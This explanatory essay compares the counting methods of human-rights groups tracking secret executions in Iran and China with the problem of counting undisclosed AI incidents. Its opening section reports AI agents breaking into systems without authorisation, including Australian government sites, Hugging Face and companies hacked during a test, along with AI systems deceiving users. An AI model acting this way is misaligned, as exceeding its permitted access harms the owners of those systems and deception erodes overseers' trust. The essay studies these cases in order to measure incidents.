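# Estimating Undisclosed AI Incidents with the Methods Used to Count Secret Executions

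## Why executions and AI incidents are both hard to count

Several governments execute prisoners and keep the number secret. Human rights groups count these executions using court judgments, news reports, and information from families and lawyers, and they have rules for deciding which reports to accept. Incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) are also hard to count. Criminals misuse AI systems, and the systems sometimes break into computers without permission, but the public learns of some cases months late and never learns of others. Using the human rights groups' rules to count undisclosed AI incidents is still only a proposal. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) is perhaps the closest published work. It applies a statistical technique for incomplete lists to the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

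### The groups that count secret executions

China and Viet Nam classify their data on the death penalty as state secrets, and little or no information came out of Belarus, Laos and North Korea in 2025, according to Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026). Amnesty has worked for the abolition of the death penalty since 1977, so it has an obvious interest in large numbers and needs a strict counting rule to be believed. It reports only executions for which it has "reasonable confirmation". Its worldwide total for 2025, at least 2,707, leaves out the thousands of executions that it believes took place in China.

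The Dui Hua Foundation, a much smaller group in San Francisco, does publish figures for China. John Kamm, a businessman turned human rights activist, founded it with friends in April 1999, according to Dui Hua's *Since 1999*. Its name means "dialogue" in Chinese, and its staff talk directly to Chinese officials and give them lists of prisoners with requests for information. By 2024 Dui Hua had submitted 500 such requests about some 2,210 prisoners and received answers on 1,070 of them. Its researchers also search Chinese court websites and other open sources for names and verdicts, as Dui Hua's *Our Unique Approach* describes. Most of this work concerns political and religious prisoners, and the execution figures are a well-regarded sideline.

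The Chinese state very probably knows how many people it executes. China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, regained the power to review all death sentences in 2007, so one institution sees every case. Officials have kept the figure secret even while reforming the death penalty system. *Body Count Politics* (2020), a study based partly on 73 interviews with legal insiders, traces how this secrecy has influenced policy and legal work. Outsiders counting executions are therefore trying to estimate a number that the government probably already has, whereas nobody has recorded some of the AI incidents that are missing from public counts.

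### What an AI incident is

An AI incident is an event in which the use, misuse or failure of an AI system caused harm or broke a stated limit. A stated limit is a rule someone set for the system beforehand, such as an instruction to stay inside a test environment. Whoever counts incidents has to set the exact threshold for what qualifies. A hazard is an event or condition that could have led to an incident but did not.

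The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a narrower definition. In its *Name it to tame it*, an event is an incident only if it leads to actual harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If an AI agent enters a computer without permission but damages nothing, the event may be only a hazard under this definition, but it is an incident under the broader one because the agent broke a limit. The choice of definition matters now because many of the events that have alarmed governments in 2026 were break-ins with little proven damage.

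Voice-clone fraud is a plain case of misuse, because the AI system does what its user wants. A criminal uses it to turn a recording of someone's voice into new speech in that voice, then phones a relative to ask for money. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses this fraud to show how indirect the evidence can be. For most AI harms, data on how many people are exposed does not exist or is not public, so the paper suggests combining census figures with survey answers about scams.

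In June 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and without being asked to, while the company was training and testing them. OpenAI is the developer in this case, meaning the organisation that trains an AI model and offers it to others. It described the incident and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports on the case, dates the access to 18 June, OpenAI's discovery of it to mid-August, and the company's first notice to the Australian agency to 10 September. The notice came 84 days after the access, and OpenAI had known about it for only about the last four weeks of that period.

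### Who finds out first, and why they may keep quiet

OpenAI found the Australian case by reviewing records of its own training and testing. Developers are often well placed to do this because they run the systems and can keep logs, but they are not always the first to know of an incident. A family that loses money to a cloned voice knows about the fraud long before any developer does, and may never learn that AI was involved. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the public learned of the recent break-ins from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that the agents breached, and AI firms themselves.

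Customers see a great deal of AI behaviour but report little of it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched the social network X for users' accounts of AI systems behaving deceptively, and acknowledges that many users who encounter odd behaviour tell nobody. Some do not recognise it as noteworthy, while professional programmers may recognise it but be bound by confidentiality.

A developer that knows of an incident has several reasons to say nothing, and legal exposure is probably the most obvious. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that American regulators can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, and that prosecutors could argue that the company recklessly allowed its AI system to commit a crime. Concealing a known weakness also carries legal risk, which gives developers some reason to disclose it. But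 Merken and Scarcella found no broad duty in US law to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines the term narrowly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, state officials said that the break-in fell below the threshold.

Reputation is another reason. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained publicly that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). A company that sees a competitor criticized this way may decide to report sooner, or to stay silent unless asked.

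Other motives are easier to defend. Describing a security flaw publicly before it is fixed can help attackers. Records of an incident may contain users' private conversations, and even a bare category can identify someone if the combination of details is rare enough. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, raises this privacy problem and the fear of exposing intellectual property. Companies may also want to finish investigating first, which was OpenAI's explanation for the four-week Australian delay. Outsiders can't tell whether such a delay comes from wanting to get the facts right or from wanting to put off bad news.

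Reporting rules can be designed to encourage disclosure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* offers European aviation rules as a model. They require people to report incidents, but treat those who report non-punitively and remove identifying details. GovAI's brief proposes trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection if they report incidents early and candidly.

### Minimum counts and estimates

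A minimum count is the number of separate events that meet a standard of evidence, so the true total should be at least that high. An estimate is a figure for the true total, including events that no outsider has recorded, and it depends on stated assumptions.

Suppose a company's AI assistant sometimes deletes customers' files, and someone outside the company collects twelve reports of this in one year. One report is about a deletion from the year before. Another gives no date, place or name, and a third is an anonymous post that nobody can check. The person counting excludes reports that are out of scope, too vague or unconfirmed, and so leaves out all three.

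The other nine reports describe only six deletions. A customer's complaint, a lawsuit and a news article all describe the loss of the same archive. Two colleagues who saw a second loss each reported it, and the remaining four reports each describe a different deletion. De-duplication means finding these overlaps so that each event is counted once.

The counter also needs a confirmation rule, which sets the evidence required to count an event. Here the rule might require either a document, such as a court filing, or two independent sources. Sources are independent if neither got its information from the other and they did not both get it from the same origin, so a news article that only repeats the customer's complaint would not count as a second source. If all six deletions meet this rule, the minimum count is six.

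Now suppose that the company announced three of the six, and that a former employee says it announces about one deletion in four. That fraction is the disclosure share, the part of all events that the responsible body makes public. Three announcements at one in four imply twelve deletions, twice the minimum count. If the share is actually one in ten, they imply thirty. The share cannot be higher than one half, because the counter has confirmed six deletions and the company announced only three of them. So the estimate cannot be lower than six, but how far it exceeds six depends almost entirely on how much anyone trusts the former employee.

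Amnesty's total is a minimum count, while Dui Hua's figures for China, such as 2,000 executions in 2018, are estimates. Amnesty declines to estimate Chinese executions because it wants China to publish the number, according to ABA Journal's *Innocence project movement in China rises to aid the wrongfully convicted*. The two groups' figures differ because they are answering different questions, not because they disagree about the facts.

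Public databases already provide something like a minimum count of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both gather news reports of individual events, and Mengesha and colleagues treat their contents as a hard lower bound on harm. That holds only if each entry describes a real, distinct event. One false story or missed duplicate can push a count above the real number of recorded events, so the counting rules need great care.

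The databases also depend on what journalists cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors, warns that such databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking firms. In its data, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's systems might fail more often, have more users, or get more attention from reporters. A raw count cannot separate these explanations.

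### Four groups of missing incidents

Incidents missing from a public list fall into four groups: those the developer knows about but withholds, those it publishes only as totals, those nobody has detected yet, and those the developer could never have seen. An outside counter's options for dealing with the gap depend on the group.

Withheld incidents are the closest match to secret executions, because the responsible body has the facts. The withholding may be temporary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Other incidents may never become public. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle security flaws, raises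 the possibility that a company could quietly fix a flaw that somebody has exploited. Leaks, victims' accounts and legal duties to report can all reveal withheld incidents.

A developer may announce how many abusive accounts it closed or how many complaints it received without giving details of any single case, which makes the totals hard to use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurance, reports this problem with notices filed under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Several users may have complained about the same event, and the published figures do not link the actions taken to particular notices. Outsiders therefore cannot remove duplicates or check whether a case in the newspapers is already in the total. The total also rises when a company spends more on detection, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

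Undetected incidents have no real counterpart among executions, since a state knows when it executes someone. Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never enter the records, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies it to AI. Its evidence is that a first scan by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, missed one of four incidents, and that the company's offline monitoring does not cover all internal use. Outsiders sometimes find earlier activity. According to *Deviant Machines*, the first known activity by such agents was in May 2026, until the research organisation Transluce compiled a dataset with traces from March and perhaps from November 2025. The Australian break-in went undetected for about two months, until OpenAI's review in August. It was then withheld until September, when it was disclosed, so a count of withheld incidents can change sharply depending on when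 it is made.

Developers cannot see some incidents at all. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run a private copy. If a fraudster uses such a model to clone voices on a home computer, the developer receives no record of it and cannot report the fraud. *Scheming in the wild* concludes that outsiders cannot work out the true rate of deceptive AI behaviour without developers' internal monitoring data. Even that data would not be enough for models running on other people's machines, because the evidence is held by victims, banks, the police and anyone who examines the computer.

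## How Amnesty and Iran Human Rights count executions

Iran executed at least 2,159 people in 2025 according to Amnesty International, and at least 1,639 according to Iran Human Rights' *Annual Report on the Death Penalty in Iran 2025* (2026). Iran Human Rights, a non-governmental organisation based in Oslo, has counted Iranian executions every year since 2008 and shares unpublished information with Amnesty. The two groups' totals for 2024 were almost identical, at 972 and 975 respectively. The groups draw on many of the same reports but have different rules for which ones to accept, and this difference affected the totals much more in 2025.

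### Amnesty's rules

Amnesty uses official figures, court judgments, news reports, information from families and lawyers, and other organisations' findings, in a mix that depends on the country. For the United States, it uses what prison departments, courts and the media publish. The Taliban authorities published Afghanistan's figure of six executions, and reportedly carried out all six in public. Saudi Arabia's official sources announced 356. Iran announces few of its executions, so most of Amnesty's Iranian total comes from organisations abroad that have contacts in the prisons.

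Amnesty does not specify how many sources or what type of document its standard of "reasonable confirmation" requires. Its entry for Iraq suggests that a credible report is not enough by itself. Amnesty received information it considered credible about secret executions there, carried out without notice to lawyers or relatives, but it could not corroborate this information against official sources and published no figure for the country. This flexibility is useful to a group covering the whole world, because the evidence available in Florida is very different from the evidence available in Baghdad. But an outsider who applies the standard to a doubtful case can't be confident of reaching the same answer as Amnesty.

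Amnesty's count for each calendar year covers judicial executions, meaning those that carry out a court's death sentence. It leaves out extrajudicial killings, such as soldiers shooting a suspect, however good the evidence is. Iran Human Rights uses a similar definition and lists some of the deaths it excludes: suspicious deaths in custody, deaths under torture, and deaths of death row prisoners before their execution.

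These limits keep the count comparable from year to year, but a narrow count can fall while a government is killing more people. In January 2026 the Iranian authorities carried out what Iran Human Rights calls the largest mass killing of protesters in the Islamic Republic's history. Those deaths are not judicial executions, so the count excludes them. Iran Human Rights had recorded at least 532 executions by the end of August 2026, down from about 870 at the same point in 2025, based on figures in its report *At Least 171 Executions in September 2025; 1042 Hanged in 9 Months*.

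A zero in Amnesty's tables means that Amnesty recorded no executions, though some may have taken place. Its figure for Belarus in 2025 is zero, but the Belarusian authorities execute prisoners in strict secrecy and did not answer its requests for information. The whereabouts of two men whose death sentences the Supreme Court upheld in 2020 and 2024 remain unknown. Amnesty leaves the entry for the State of Palestine blank because the armed conflict made any figure impossible to confirm.

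Amnesty marks some of its uncertainty with a plus sign. Saudi Arabia's entry is "356+", meaning that Amnesty confirmed 356 executions and believes there were more. A "+" with no number means that Amnesty has corroborated more than one execution but lacks the information to give a credible minimum. Amnesty counts each of these entries as two in regional and world totals.

Amnesty updates its figures online when it receives new information after publication and can verify it. Such information can take a long time to emerge. For Belarus, Amnesty cites a 2023 article by the human rights centre Viasna about a prisoner whose date of death came out more than a year after the execution. Iran Human Rights first announced 171 executions for September 2025 and had raised the figure to 188 by the time of its annual report. It has also revised figures downwards. A note added to its *At Least 98 Executions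 in June and 612 in First 6 Months* (2025) reduces the number of people executed for spying for Israel from nine to eight.

### How the total of 2,707 adds up

Amnesty's world total for 2025 is simple to rebuild, because Amnesty publishes an entry for each of the 17 countries where it recorded executions.

| Country | Entry | Number added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 2,159+ | 2,159 |
| Saudi Arabia | 356+ | 356 |
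| Yemen | 51+ | 51 |
| United States | 47 | 47 |
| Egypt | 23 | 23 |
| Kuwait | 17 | 17 |
| Singapore | 17 | 17 |
| Somalia | 17+ | 17 |
| Afghanistan | 6 | 6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 3 |
| Japan, South Sudan, Taiwan | 1 each | 3 |
| China, Iraq, North Korea, Viet Nam | + each | 8 |
| **Total** | | **2,707** |

The figures for the thirteen countries that have one add up to 2,699. The other eight executions in the total are placeholders, two for each country marked with only a "+". Two is the smallest whole number that fits "more than one", so this convention includes these countries in the total without inventing a figure for them.

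For China the placeholder is far too low. Amnesty stopped publishing estimates for the country in 2009 and adds only two Chinese executions to its world total, though one of its tables gives the figure as "1,000s". Its account of the year in China describes seven individual executions. Canada's foreign ministry disclosed that China had executed four people with dual Chinese and Canadian nationality, China told the Japanese embassy that it had executed two men for attacks on Japanese nationals, and state media reported the execution of Bai Tianhui, a former finance executive convicted of taking bribes. "Thousands" must mean at least 2,000, and adding 2,000 would raise the world total by about three quarters.

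North Korea's bare "+" is puzzling for a different reason. The sign is supposed to mean that Amnesty has corroborated some executions. Foreign media had reported several in North Korea, but Amnesty writes that it could not verify information from the country because of the lack of independent media and restrictions on visiting. Perhaps it considers the general practice well established even though it can't verify particular cases. Either way, Amnesty seems to use the sign for rather different states of knowledge.

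Placeholders can also distort comparisons between years. Amnesty counted at least 63 executions in Iraq in 2024 but gave the country a bare "+" in 2025, which counts as two, so Iraq's contribution to the world total fell from 63 to two. Some of this fall was probably real, because Iraq largely stopped executing people after a change in the law allowed a judicial committee to review convictions. The rest may only reflect what Amnesty was able to learn, and readers can't tell from the published total how much of the fall was real.

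Iran accounts for 80% of Amnesty's world total, so the total depends mainly on how Amnesty handles reports from Iran. If Amnesty had used Iran Human Rights' count of 1,639, its world total would have been 2,187, and the increase over 2024 would have been 44% instead of 78%.

### Merging several lists for Iran

Amnesty explains in a note how it arrived at 2,159. Throughout the year it compiled reports of executions together with the Abdorrahman Boroumand Center, another human rights organisation. Some came from the Iranian authorities, and many came from seven groups: Baloch Activists Campaign, Haalvsh, Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), Human Rights in Iran, Iran Human Rights, Kurdistan Human Rights Network and Kurdpa. Four of these groups also gave Amnesty unpublished information about executions they had investigated.

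Amnesty cross-checked the reports to judge their reliability and avoid duplication. The note does not give the matching criteria. The natural details to compare are the prisoner's name, the prison, the date and the charge, but each can cause errors. Two groups may spell a Kurdish or Baluchi name differently. One may give the date of the hanging, and the other the date when the family received the body. If the person comparing the lists misses such a match, one death is counted twice. Two deaths can also be counted as one, particularly when a prison hangs several men on one morning and two of them have the same common name.

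De-duplication is harder when records contain less detail. Human Rights Activists in Iran, which runs HRANA, counted 2,063 executions in 2025, of 1,807 men, 61 women and 195 people whose sex it did not know. A Persian given name usually indicates sex, so the group probably had no full name in many of those 195 cases. Without a name, a report of "a man hanged in Isfahan on Wednesday" could describe a prisoner who is already on another list. The 2,063 executions came from 1,743 reports, evidently because a single report can cover several deaths. Reports therefore have to be split into individual executions before they can be compared.

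Merging lists gives Amnesty much wider coverage than it could get alone. Haalvsh and Baloch Activists Campaign have contacts in the Baluchi community, and the two Kurdish organisations have them among Kurds. Amnesty counted at least 151 Baluchis and 126 Kurds among those executed in 2025. An organisation working mainly through lawyers in Tehran would very likely have missed some of them.

The drawback is that Amnesty has to rely on other people's investigations. It writes that it cannot investigate each execution through primary sources because there are so many, in dozens of prisons. In a few cases it spoke directly to families and lawyers and read court verdicts. It also asked the organisations for more information about their methods. So Amnesty mostly vets the organisations and compares their lists, and its total includes any error it misses in both steps.

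Agreement between lists is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the Iranian groups read one another's work. Iran Human Rights includes other human rights organisations among its unofficial channels. Human Rights Activists' *Annual Statistical Report of Human Rights Conditions in Iran 2025* (2025) attributes about a quarter of its material, on all subjects, to news and human rights sources other than HRANA and the government. If a prisoner phones one group and two others repeat the story, all three lists will include the execution on one prisoner's word. Amnesty would have to know where each group first heard the news to treat the lists as independent sources.

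### Iran Human Rights' two-source rule

Iran Human Rights has a more definite confirmation rule. It counts every execution that an official Iranian source announces. Official sources include the judiciary's and police's websites, state broadcasting, and state-run news agencies and newspapers. In 2025, official sources announced 113 executions, under 7% of the group's total. Iran Human Rights counts other executions only when two independent sources confirm them. These are often eyewitnesses, relatives, lawyers, or people working inside the prisons and the judiciary.

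Iran Human Rights' *Secret and Unannounced Executions in 2025* gives the number of unannounced executions as 1,526. The annual report's summary gives 1,524, which looks like a mistake, since subtracting the 113 announced executions from the total of 1,639 leaves 1,526, and the report's monthly figures also add up to 1,526. The error doesn't affect the total, and readers can find it because the group publishes the component figures along with the total.

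The rule may be slightly looser than it sounds. Iran Human Rights writes that two or more independent sources verify "many" of the unannounced cases, and that in some cases it has photographs that can document the execution. It also uses death and funeral notices. It excluded reports that lacked either sufficient documentation or confirmation by two sources, which suggests that a good document can sometimes replace a second source. That would be sensible, because a funeral notice with a name, a photograph and a date is hard to produce by mistake, although somebody could forge one. Similarly, Iran Human Rights' *A Village of Graves*, a study of executions for drug offences, relies on two separate sources for "the vast majority" of its cases. It also used geolocation (working out where an image was taken) for a village in Lorestan province. The village has fewer than 400 inhabitants, and the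 authorities have executed around 70 of its people for drug offences since 2010.

The two-source rule prevents a single confused or dishonest informant from adding a death to the count, and the group can explain it to a sceptic in one sentence. Avoiding false reports matters in Iran because one embarrassing error could damage years of work. If Iran Human Rights announced an execution and the prisoner then appeared alive on state television, the authorities could easily cast doubt on every other case.

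But for each unannounced execution, the rule normally requires two people inside Iran to risk prosecution. Iran Human Rights notes that reporting human rights violations to organisations like itself is a crime there. Executions are more likely to go uncounted when prisoners have no relatives nearby, or relatives too frightened to talk. I expect this to affect foreigners and poor families in remote provinces most.

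### The 553 excluded reports

In 2025 Iran Human Rights left 553 reported executions out of its count because it could not confirm them through two independent sources. In each of the four previous years it had excluded between 39 and 48. A sharp rise in executions explains only part of this increase, because the group also excluded a larger share of the unannounced executions it heard about. That share rose from roughly one in twenty in 2024, when the group counted about 880 unannounced executions, to more than one in four in 2025.

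Iran Human Rights writes that it cannot rule out that some of these reports came from a disinformation campaign by the Islamic Republic to discredit human rights organisations, though it does not say that it has caught anyone planting a report. The idea is plausible, since observers have suspected similar tactics before. The New Arab's *How authorities use disinformation against Iranian dissidents and opposition media* describes how the satellite channel Iran International, citing sources inside the country, reported that Iranian officials were about to flee to Venezuela. Media experts doubted the story and warned of a disinformation campaign by the authorities. An Iranian legislator had already mocked the opposition media, saying that if their reports were true, there should be no officials left in Iran.

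Fear among informants could also have produced the 553. If news of an execution can reach Iran Human Rights through a relative or a fellow prisoner, and each channel works 97% of the time, the group would hear about roughly 941 of 1,000 executions from both people (0.97 × 0.97) and about 58 from only one. It would exclude those 58, or about 6% of the executions it heard about. If each channel worked only 84% of the time, the group would hear about 706 from both people and 269 from only one, and would exclude about 28%.

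These percentages were chosen to be close to the real ones, and the model is too simple, because a prison that confiscates phones may cut off both channels at once. Still, it shows that a fairly modest loss of access could leave many true reports with a single source. Under the two-source rule, the share of executions the group confirms in the example falls from 94% to 71%, while the share it hears about from at least one person hardly changes. A strict count can therefore understate an increase in executions just when repression is getting worse.

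Informants had reason to be more afraid. After the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran passed a law that made the death penalty mandatory for vaguely worded offences including "cooperation with hostile governments", and it came into force on 15 October, according to Amnesty. A prison employee might well decide that sending names to an organisation in Norway had become too dangerous. This explanation and the suspicion of planted reports are both guesses about motives, and both could be true of different cases among the 553.

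Time may help to separate true reports from false ones. A real execution leaves a grave and a family, and sometimes a funeral notice that surfaces months later, so Iran Human Rights should eventually be able to confirm some of the true reports. False reports would stay unconfirmed, or the supposed victim would turn up alive. Planted reports could still pass the two-source rule, because an intelligence service that controls the prisons could feed the same story to a lawyer and a prisoner, who would then appear to confirm each other.

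### Comparing the counts for Iran

Almost all of the gap of 520 between the two counts for 2025 seems to have opened in the second half of the year. Amnesty recorded 654 executions from January to June, and Iran Human Rights had recorded 612 for the same months by early July. Iran Human Rights' annual report places 60% of the year's 1,639 executions in the second half, which implies that its first-half figure later rose to roughly 650. For July to December, Amnesty recorded 1,505 executions and Iran Human Rights roughly 990.

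Figures from another group, Hengaw, fit this timing. *Iran executes over 1,000 people within nine months* (2025) gives 1,002 executions by 21 September, and Iran Human Rights had counted 1,042 by the end of that month, so the two counts were close at that stage.

The full-year figures also show which kinds of execution the groups disagree about.

| Executions in Iran, 2025 | Iran Human Rights | Human Rights Activists in Iran | Amnesty |
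|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,639 | 2,063 | 2,159 |
| For drug offences | 795 | about 927 | 998 |
| Of women | 48 | 61 | 61 |
| In public | 11 | 11 | 11 |

All three report the same number of public executions, which crowds can see. Amnesty and Iran Human Rights also agree on 13 executions for espionage, a charge that the authorities like to publicise. They disagree about drug offences, where official sources announced only three of the 795 executions that Iran Human Rights counted. The confirmation rule matters mainly for executions that the state does not announce.

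The 553 reports that Iran Human Rights excluded may explain much of the gap between its total and Amnesty's, but the totals alone cannot confirm this. Accepting all 553 would have raised Iran Human Rights' total from 1,639 to 2,192, only 33 more than Amnesty's. Amnesty uses Iran Human Rights as a source, and a less rigid rule might well have let it accept many of the same reports. But similar totals do not show that two lists contain the same people. Amnesty could have rejected half of the 553 and found a similar number of other executions through Haalvsh or the Kurdish groups. It may also have left out some of the 1,639 that Iran Human Rights counted.

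The two published figures do not contradict each other, because both are minimum counts, and Amnesty's is the more informative if it is sound. Amnesty's figure would be too high only if its list contained more false reports and undetected duplicates than it omits real executions. That seems unlikely to me because so many executions probably go unreported, but a large campaign to plant false reports would make it more likely.

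The choice of rule has a larger effect on the trend. Between 2024 and 2025, executions rose by 68% according to Iran Human Rights, 119% according to Human Rights Activists in Iran, and 122% according to Amnesty. Someone trying to prove a case against a government that will contest every name has good reason to prefer the lower count. But it is better to use both counts to judge how fast executions are increasing, since the strict rule may have missed much of the increase and the looser one may have let in false reports.

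The disagreement has continued into 2026. A 9 October statement in HRANA's *HRA Welcomes Swift Action from Meta and Google* puts the year's executions so far at 932. Iran Human Rights had counted 532 through the end of August, when it was recording about 80 a month, so the extra weeks probably account for only about a quarter of the difference.

Comparing the two lists would settle part of the question. A researcher who had the names, prisons and dates behind each total could count how many of the 553 excluded executions appear among Amnesty's 2,159. For each match, the researcher would still need to find out who first reported the death, because both organizations may have learned of it from the same person.

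## How Dui Hua estimates totals, and how outside counts compare with fuller figures

Amnesty and Iran Human Rights count executions one by one. The Dui Hua Foundation does this for China too, using a log of executions reported online to produce a minimum count. It also estimates the total, which it could never reach by adding up confirmed cases, based on information from people who may have seen the secret figure. For the period around 2010, the estimate is about seven times the minimum count.

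### Asking people who may know the number

Dui Hua (2014) explained how it reached its estimate of 2,400 executions for 2013. Early in 2014, a judicial official with access to the secret annual totals told John Kamm that executions had fallen by around 20% in 2013. Dui Hua applied that percentage to its own estimate of 3,000 for 2012, so any error in the 2012 figure carries over to 2013. If the true number for 2012 was between 2,500 and 3,500, and "around 20%" meant anything from 15% to 25%, the number for 2013 could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 3,000.

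Dui Hua was able to check this against published remarks. *Southern Weekly*, a Guangzhou newspaper, reported that a former senior judge of the Supreme People's Court had told a seminar in July 2014 that executions were down to one-tenth of the highest number since 1979. For the peak, Dui Hua used a published figure of 24,000 people sentenced to death in 1983, the first year of the "Strike Hard" campaign against crime. One-tenth of that is 2,400, the same number Dui Hua already had.

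The match is weaker than it looks, because the 24,000 are death sentences, while the judge, in Dui Hua's account, was talking about executions. Chinese courts can suspend a death sentence for two years, and most prisoners with suspended sentences are never executed. If the state carried out two thirds of the 24,000 sentences, the peak was 16,000 executions, and one-tenth of that is 1,600. The judge may have meant death sentences, in which case 2,400 would be the recent number of death sentences, and executions would probably be lower. The check supports 2,400 executions only if the state executed nearly everyone it sentenced to death in 1983. That is possible, since provincial courts could approve death sentences themselves that year, but Dui Hua gives no evidence for it.

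Journalists also confuse death sentences with executions. DW's *China 'executed 2,400' people in 2013* (2014) reported the 24,000 death sentences as 24,000 executions and misdated them to 1982. *Supreme Court Procedure Reduces Death Sentences by 60%* (Shan and Li, 2016) describes a fall in executions, although its headline refers to death sentences.

Another remark in *Southern Weekly* fits the estimate less well. An expert told the newspaper that executions may have fallen by more than a third nationwide since 2007, and by nearly half in some places. Dui Hua quotes this too, but its own figures fall by 63% between 2007 and 2013. That is more than a third, but it would make a fall of nearly half smaller than the national one, and the expert presumably mentioned those places because their fall was unusually large. A drop of just over a third from 2007 would leave about 4,000 executions a year.

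Dui Hua's full series is as follows.

| Year | Estimated executions in China | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 12,000 | first estimate |
| 2003 and 2004 | 10,000 each | down 17% |
| 2005 | 8,000 | down 20% |
| 2006 | 7,000 | down 13% |
| 2007 | 6,500 | down 7% |
| 2008 to 2010 | 5,000 each | down 23% |
| 2011 | 4,000 | down 20% |
| 2012 | 3,000 | down 25% |
| 2013 | 2,400 | down 20% |
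| 2016 | 2,000 | down 17% over three years |
| 2017 | 2,200 | up 10% |
| 2018 | 2,000 | down 9% |

Dui Hua's estimates fall by only 7% from 2006 to 2007, which is a suspiciously small drop. The Supreme People's Court resumed its reviews in January 2007, and according to Trevaskes, in *Death Penalty Reform*, the court said that executions fell by a third that year. Dui Hua's 2006 estimate may be too low, because Shan and Li cite Chinese academics who put that year's executions at more than 10,000. Taking a third off 10,000 gives about 6,700, close to Dui Hua's estimate for 2007.

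Dui Hua's 2011 figure of about 4,000 executions also came from conversations, held with Chinese officials at a conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China executes about 4,000 people a year, reports U.S. group* (2011). Wang, in *Beijing cuts the number of executions, but keeps world record*, adds that it rested partly on a Chinese legal scholar's claim that executions had halved since 2007. But half of Dui Hua's 2007 figure is 3,250, while 4,000 is half of its 2005 figure. Either the scholar rounded loosely or the starting year was imprecise.

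The evidence supports the general size of Dui Hua's estimates better than their yearly changes. In March 2004 Chen Zhonglin, a law dean and national legislator, said that China executed "nearly 10,000" people a year, then explained that this was an estimate based on tabulations by scholars and other legislators. Another estimate, based on internal Communist Party documents, was 60,000 deaths between 1997 and 2001, or 15,000 a year, including people whom the police killed during pursuits and arrests. Amnesty International quotes both figures in a 2004 report on China. For later years, Dui Hua cites a *Southern Weekly* feature on the court's review staff, who handle thousands of capital cases a year. That caseload rules out a total in the hundreds unless the court rejects most sentences, and a former judge put the share it overturns at under 10%. Dui Hua's estimates are probably right to within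 a factor of two, which is good for a state secret but too rough to show whether executions rose or fell between 2016 and 2018.

Dui Hua's latest estimate is 2,000 executions for 2018. The BBC's *Kontris wey carry out di highest number of executions in 2024* (2025), a report in Pidgin, says that Dui Hua gave no details for later years and refused to comment on the current situation. Anyone who quotes 2,000 as China's current number is therefore using an estimate for a year that ended almost eight years ago.

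### Logging what the Chinese media report

In the last quarter of 2009, Dui Hua began collecting every report of an execution it could find online, mostly in Chinese media, and recording the prisoner's name, the date, the place and the charges. By 30 September 2010, after one year, it had logged exactly 700 executions. It called this an absolute minimum that "tells us nothing" about how many executions took place. Its estimate for 2009, from knowledgeable sources, was nearly 5,000. If that estimate is right, the log included roughly one execution in seven.

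The log has regional gaps. Dui Hua found no executions in Heilongjiang province and one in Shanghai. Heilongjiang had about 38 million people, nearly 3% of China's population, so its proportional share of the 700 would have been 20. Shanghai's would have been 12. Courts in both places may have executed fewer people than that, but it is hard to believe that Heilongjiang executed no one for a year. Dui Hua suspects tighter restrictions on reporting, and presumes that they also apply in Xinjiang and Tibet, where it had too few reports to tell whether courts treated ethnic minorities differently.

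At least 59 of the 700 executions took place in the week before 26 June, the international day against drug abuse, including 20 on the Friday. An average week had 13 or 14. Courts probably hold drug executions until this date, since Amnesty reported more than 230 executions in several cities on the same day in 1996, according to the BBC. But courts that execute people to send a message also want newspapers to cover it, while an ordinary execution in March may get no coverage. The log therefore probably exaggerates both the June peak and the share of executions that are for drug crimes.

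Selective publicity is less likely to explain some patterns in the log. At least 54% of the logged executions fell on a Thursday or Friday, which looks like a result of court scheduling, since officials have no obvious reason to announce Friday executions and hide Tuesday ones. The log is useful for finding patterns like this, which a national total would not show, but averages taken from it need care. In 2016 Dui Hua calculated from the log that prisoners wait an average of two months between death sentence and execution. Its later study of 261 court decisions from 2015 to 2019 found that the Supreme People's Court alone took an average of 190 days to review a case. The averages may differ because they start from different dates, or because the executions that reach the news are those carried out sooner after sentencing.

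Dui Hua's more recent logs are much shorter, with 120 executions in 2022 and 153 in 2023. If China was still executing 2,000 people a year, the 2023 log included one in thirteen executions, about half the 2010 share. But nobody has published an estimate to compare that log with, and the fall from 700 to 153 could come from fewer executions, less reporting, or both.

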